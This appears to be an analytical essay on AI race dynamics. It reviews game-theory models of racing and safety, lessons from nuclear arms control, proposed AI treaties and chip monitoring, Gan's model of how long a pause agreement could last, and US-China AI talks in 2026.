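Governments and companies disagree about *p*. Suppose that, with Grace's original payoffs, one player puts it at 0.3 and the other at 0.6. The first will build whatever the second does. The second would prefer that nobody built, but it expects the first to build and so builds too. If the second player instead puts *p* at 0.95, it does not build, and the first builds alone and expects to gain 3. Either way, the less worried player decides whether the technology gets built.

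This supports the objection that restraint by careful people achieves little. It also suggests that they should try to persuade the first player. Making the second player more worried would not help, but if evidence moved the first player from 0.3 to 0.6, both could safely hold back. Each would also have to know that the other had changed its mind. A warning shot that both sides hear about, or shared test results, could do this better than private research.

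### Racing with safety work

The danger is fixed in the three games, but builders can spend effort on reducing it. In a more complicated model, Grace lets each player divide its effort between safety and capability. More work on capability raises a player's chance of finishing first. Some of each player's safety work also helps the other player, for example because the players publish it.

She gives an example in which a player should work only on safety, even though the conditions seem to favour racing. AI built without safety work has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and a further 7 per cent chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival is racing as fast as it can. The player has a 50 per cent chance of winning if it races too, and no chance if it works only on safety. Half of that safety work reaches the rival, who has a 5 per cent chance of wasting even a safe AI.

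A rough calculation shows why. If safety work reduces danger in proportion, bringing the rival halfway to full safety cuts the combined risk from 14 per cent to 7. Letting the rival win every time, instead of half the time, adds at most 2.5 points, half of the 5 per cent chance that it would waste a safe AI. But the answer depends on how bad a rival's victory would be. Someone who put the chance of waste at 20 per cent would lose up to 10 points, more than the 7 gained, and should consider racing. People who fear Chinese victory tend to believe something like this, so their disagreement with Grace is partly about China's values rather than game theory.

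The best-known formal model, *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is more pessimistic. Each of several competing teams chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down by *s*, and if that team wins, its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. "Enmity" measures how much each team hates to lose, from 0 (it doesn't care who wins) to 1 (losing is as bad as a disaster).

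Suppose two competing AI teams know each other's abilities. The leader can choose a safety level up to its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. If it chose more, the other team would accept the risk of cutting its own safety to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. Halving the enmity raises the safety level to 0.4 and cuts the chance of disaster to 60 per cent. The danger is therefore greatest when the teams are close and their enmity is high. Adding teams can increase the danger, and so can teams knowing their relative positions, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to cut safety.

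*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are also especially dangerous. In that model, safety work can increase the total risk if it encourages people to release immature systems sooner. None of these models has been tested against a real AI race, and none includes a way for the players to make an enforceable agreement.

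### What rivals did with nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the closest historical test, since they gave whoever had them an enormous advantage and frightened everyone else. Their invention fits the claim that competition makes restraint infeasible. The United States built the bomb largely because it feared that Germany would do so first. By late 1944, American investigators had captured papers showing that Germany had made little progress, but the work continued, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left the project because of the news.

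Governments then tried to prevent an arms race and failed. The Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946, would have given an international body control of uranium and all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would have given up its bombs only after the system was in place. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949. In a 2025 study cited by Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Soviet leaders saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance.

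Later agreements did better. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, five countries kept their nuclear weapons and almost all the others promised not to acquire any and to accept inspections. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Only nine have them today, because most governments that considered building them stopped, partly because of the treaty and partly because of American protection and pressure.

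The superpowers also limited their own weapons. They capped long-range missiles in 1972, and in 1987 they agreed to destroy a class of shorter-range ones and let inspectors watch. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) followed in 1991. The world's stock of warheads fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. But the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, New START, expired in February 2026.

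So bitter rivals can restrain themselves and let each other verify it. But the superpowers did so after each had enough weapons to destroy the other, when a few hundred more made little difference and a little cheating would not have been fatal. Boudreaux and colleagues think the Non-Proliferation Treaty, too, became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. An agreement to prevent superintelligence would have to come *before* anyone had it. The proposed nuclear agreement that came closest to this was the Baruch Plan.

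Hatz reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and lists important differences between the two technologies. AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, and inspectors cannot detect chips by their radiation. Releasing a trained model for anyone to copy has no nuclear equivalent. AI has also had no Hiroshima to convince governments of the danger. Hatz concludes that the comparison is still useful, for instance as a warning about what won't work. The choice of works favours that conclusion, because the review left out those that discussed the analogy without drawing lessons from a nuclear case.

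### Proposals for an agreement

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a draft treaty that addresses the objection by seeking to include every country. The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its executive council, and other countries would join in return for security and access to permitted AI. Those that refused could face sanctions and, as a last resort, action to disrupt their projects. Scher and colleagues think that without such enforcement, a deal between the two powers would hold for only a couple of years before someone else caught up.

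The two powers would check each other with their own intelligence services as well as through the treaty's inspectors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge serious drawbacks: countries would forgo useful AI, inspections might leak secrets, and the United States would give up its technological lead. They also say the political will does not yet exist. Their proposal shows what a worldwide halt might require, but it is not evidence that governments would accept one.

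*The Closing Window*, from the same institute, examines whether governments could still restrain AI if they changed their minds later. It lists fifteen developments that might prevent this, and classifies four as reversible, six as difficult to reverse and five as almost impossible to reverse. A government's refusal to allow inspections is reversible, because the government can reconsider if it becomes frightened. Better algorithms and the release of a dangerous model are among the five that are almost impossible to reverse.

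Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but only a few are needed to run it afterwards. The model's files are also easy to copy, so a country could never prove that it had deleted every copy. Preventing the training of a dangerous model is therefore much easier than controlling the model once it exists. The essay recommends starting to track chips now, which would cost little and leave governments free to decide later.

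Military data centres would be the hardest to verify, because neither government wants foreigners inside. The essay points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under START despite deep mistrust. If no subtler method worked, rivals could switch chips off and let inspectors confirm it, though this would also stop people from using safe AI.

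Finke recommends that countries give four months' notice before leaving such an agreement. The fastest construction of a large data centre has taken about that long, so the other countries would have time to respond if a departing country began building one. A notice period would not help against a country that stayed in the agreement and cheated in secret.

Patell and Guest propose a different kind of restraint, in which the United States would keep developing AI but try to convince its rivals that it would never use AI to threaten their survival. It could do this by making public promises, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into its models' instructions, or limiting what its officials can do.

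Such a promise would be hard to believe. A government with overwhelming power might gain more by breaking its word than it would lose from a damaged reputation, and a future president might have different aims. Patell and Guest think the approach is more feasible when rivals are unsure whether AI will give anyone a decisive advantage, because a little reassurance may then be enough to prevent an attack.

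If rivals believed the promise, it could also weaken the incentive to race. Suppose a sole builder in Grace's game could take only 2 from the other player instead of 10. Building whatever the rival does would then make sense only if *p* were below about 0.08, and neither player should build if it were above 0.5. A smaller prize makes both players more willing to wait, even if neither becomes more worried about a disaster.

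### How much time a rival would have

Any agreement between rivals has to leave each of them time to respond if the other cheats. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how much time there might be. The model has a leader and a follower who is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader, and copying initially supplies 81 per cent of its progress. If the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of things to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. This suggests that a leader could pause alone for longer than people suppose, though not for the decades that some want.

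The benefit of one country pausing alone depends on whether the other still poses a danger after the first one finishes. In Gan's example, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race. It falls to 29 per cent if the leader pauses for a year to work on safety, and to 27 per cent if both do. These figures assume that the first country to finish removes the danger from the other. If both keep going until they finish, a pause by the leader alone reduces the chance only from 99 to 94 per cent.

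If both countries pause, the gap between their systems stays the same, but the number of chips keeps growing. Assuming that computing power doubles every six months, Gan estimates that a follower that cheated at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up, while one that cheated two years later would need less than six. The leader would then have less time to discover the cheating and restart its own work.

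Gan then asks whether both countries would willingly pay for enough monitoring. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't catch it in time. If the rival does, both race and the cheater gets 1. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of being caught in time reaches 32 per cent, because 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1 is about 2.5. The less time a rival has to catch up, the faster inspectors must detect cheating to keep the chance that high.

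| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Detection rate needed per month | Within what countries would pay for (5.6%)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 3.2% | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 4.5% | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 5.4% | Barely |
| 24 | 5.7 | 6.7% | No |

Each country would give up at most 1.5 for monitoring, because that is the difference between its payoffs from pausing and racing. At the cost Gan assumes, this buys a detection rate of 5.6 per cent a month, which is enough until nearly 19 months into the pause, when the catch-up time drops to 6.9 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last almost 32 months. If it costs twice as much, the countries never agree. At the original cost, the agreement lasts about 11 months if a country needs two months to restart after detecting a violation.

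Rivals with equal computing power have less time. A follower six months behind would catch up with the leader in 4.4 months, so no agreement would work at the original price. *Racing to the Precipice* also concludes that close competitors are the most dangerous. Gan estimates that an agreement could last longer, about 25 months, if both countries also did the same amount of safety research and checked that the other was doing it.

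These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose without evidence, and on the speed and danger of AI progress in a scenario by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. If both governments believed that scenario's estimate of the danger, a threat to restart the race would not be credible for the first six months, and the agreement would work only from then until about month 10. Racing also remains a stable outcome throughout. The model can be used to explain why an agreement might weaken over time, but not to predict how long a real one would last.

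Deterring cheating is also a lower standard than preventing it. At the rates in the table, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. To cut this to 5 per cent at the start of the pause, inspectors would need a detection rate of about 25 per cent a month, more than four times what the countries would pay for. If one successful violation could be catastrophic, monitoring would have to be far cheaper, or the countries far more frightened, for them to pay for enough of it. A limit on making new chips would also help, because growth in computing power shortens the time available to detect cheating.

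### The United States and China

China's commerce ministry said that China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 during trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first within those negotiations, but Biden administration officials had met Chinese counterparts in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024.

When Xi Jinping visited Washington later in September, he and President Trump agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), while Xinhua called them a dialogue on AI.

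In a speech in November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the aims of the new AI dialogue between the United States and China. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as expecting the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said the countries should have no illusions about their differences, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

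Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, they agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. This agreement goes further than a 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But nobody has explained how either side would check that the other was complying. The *United Daily News* of Taiwan reported that the next round of the dialogue would take place on 27 November.

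None of the terms announced before December 2026 limits how either country trains AI. But sharing test methods and reporting incidents might bring the two governments' estimates of the danger closer together. In Grace's game, that could lead both to hold back instead of racing. Governments can also try this kind of cooperation before they trust each other enough for inspections.

China is less clearly racing towards superintelligence than American politicians often suggest, though some of its companies plainly want to. DeepSeek's founder has said his goal is AI that matches people across all kinds of work, and Alibaba's chief executive named superintelligence as a goal in 2025. Finke estimates that the best Chinese systems are about seven months behind the best American ones, which is close enough to matter in any of these models of competition.

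The Chinese government's main AI policy of August 2025, "AI Plus", sets targets for spreading AI through industry, public services and daily life, and contains little about reaching superintelligence first. China also has far less computing power than the United States, since a few American companies own most of the world's AI compute. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. A secret Chinese project to build superintelligence is possible, but a shortage of chips would make it hard for that project to get there first.

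This evidence fits better with a Chinese government that wants to stay close behind and make money from AI than with one that has staked everything on arriving first. Its aims could change if it came to expect a decisive American advantage. Grace notes that if fear of China is all that prevents the United States from slowing down, China is well placed to propose that both countries slow down. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. His statement commits China to very little. An offer to let American inspectors into Chinese data centres would be much stronger evidence that China was willing to slow down.
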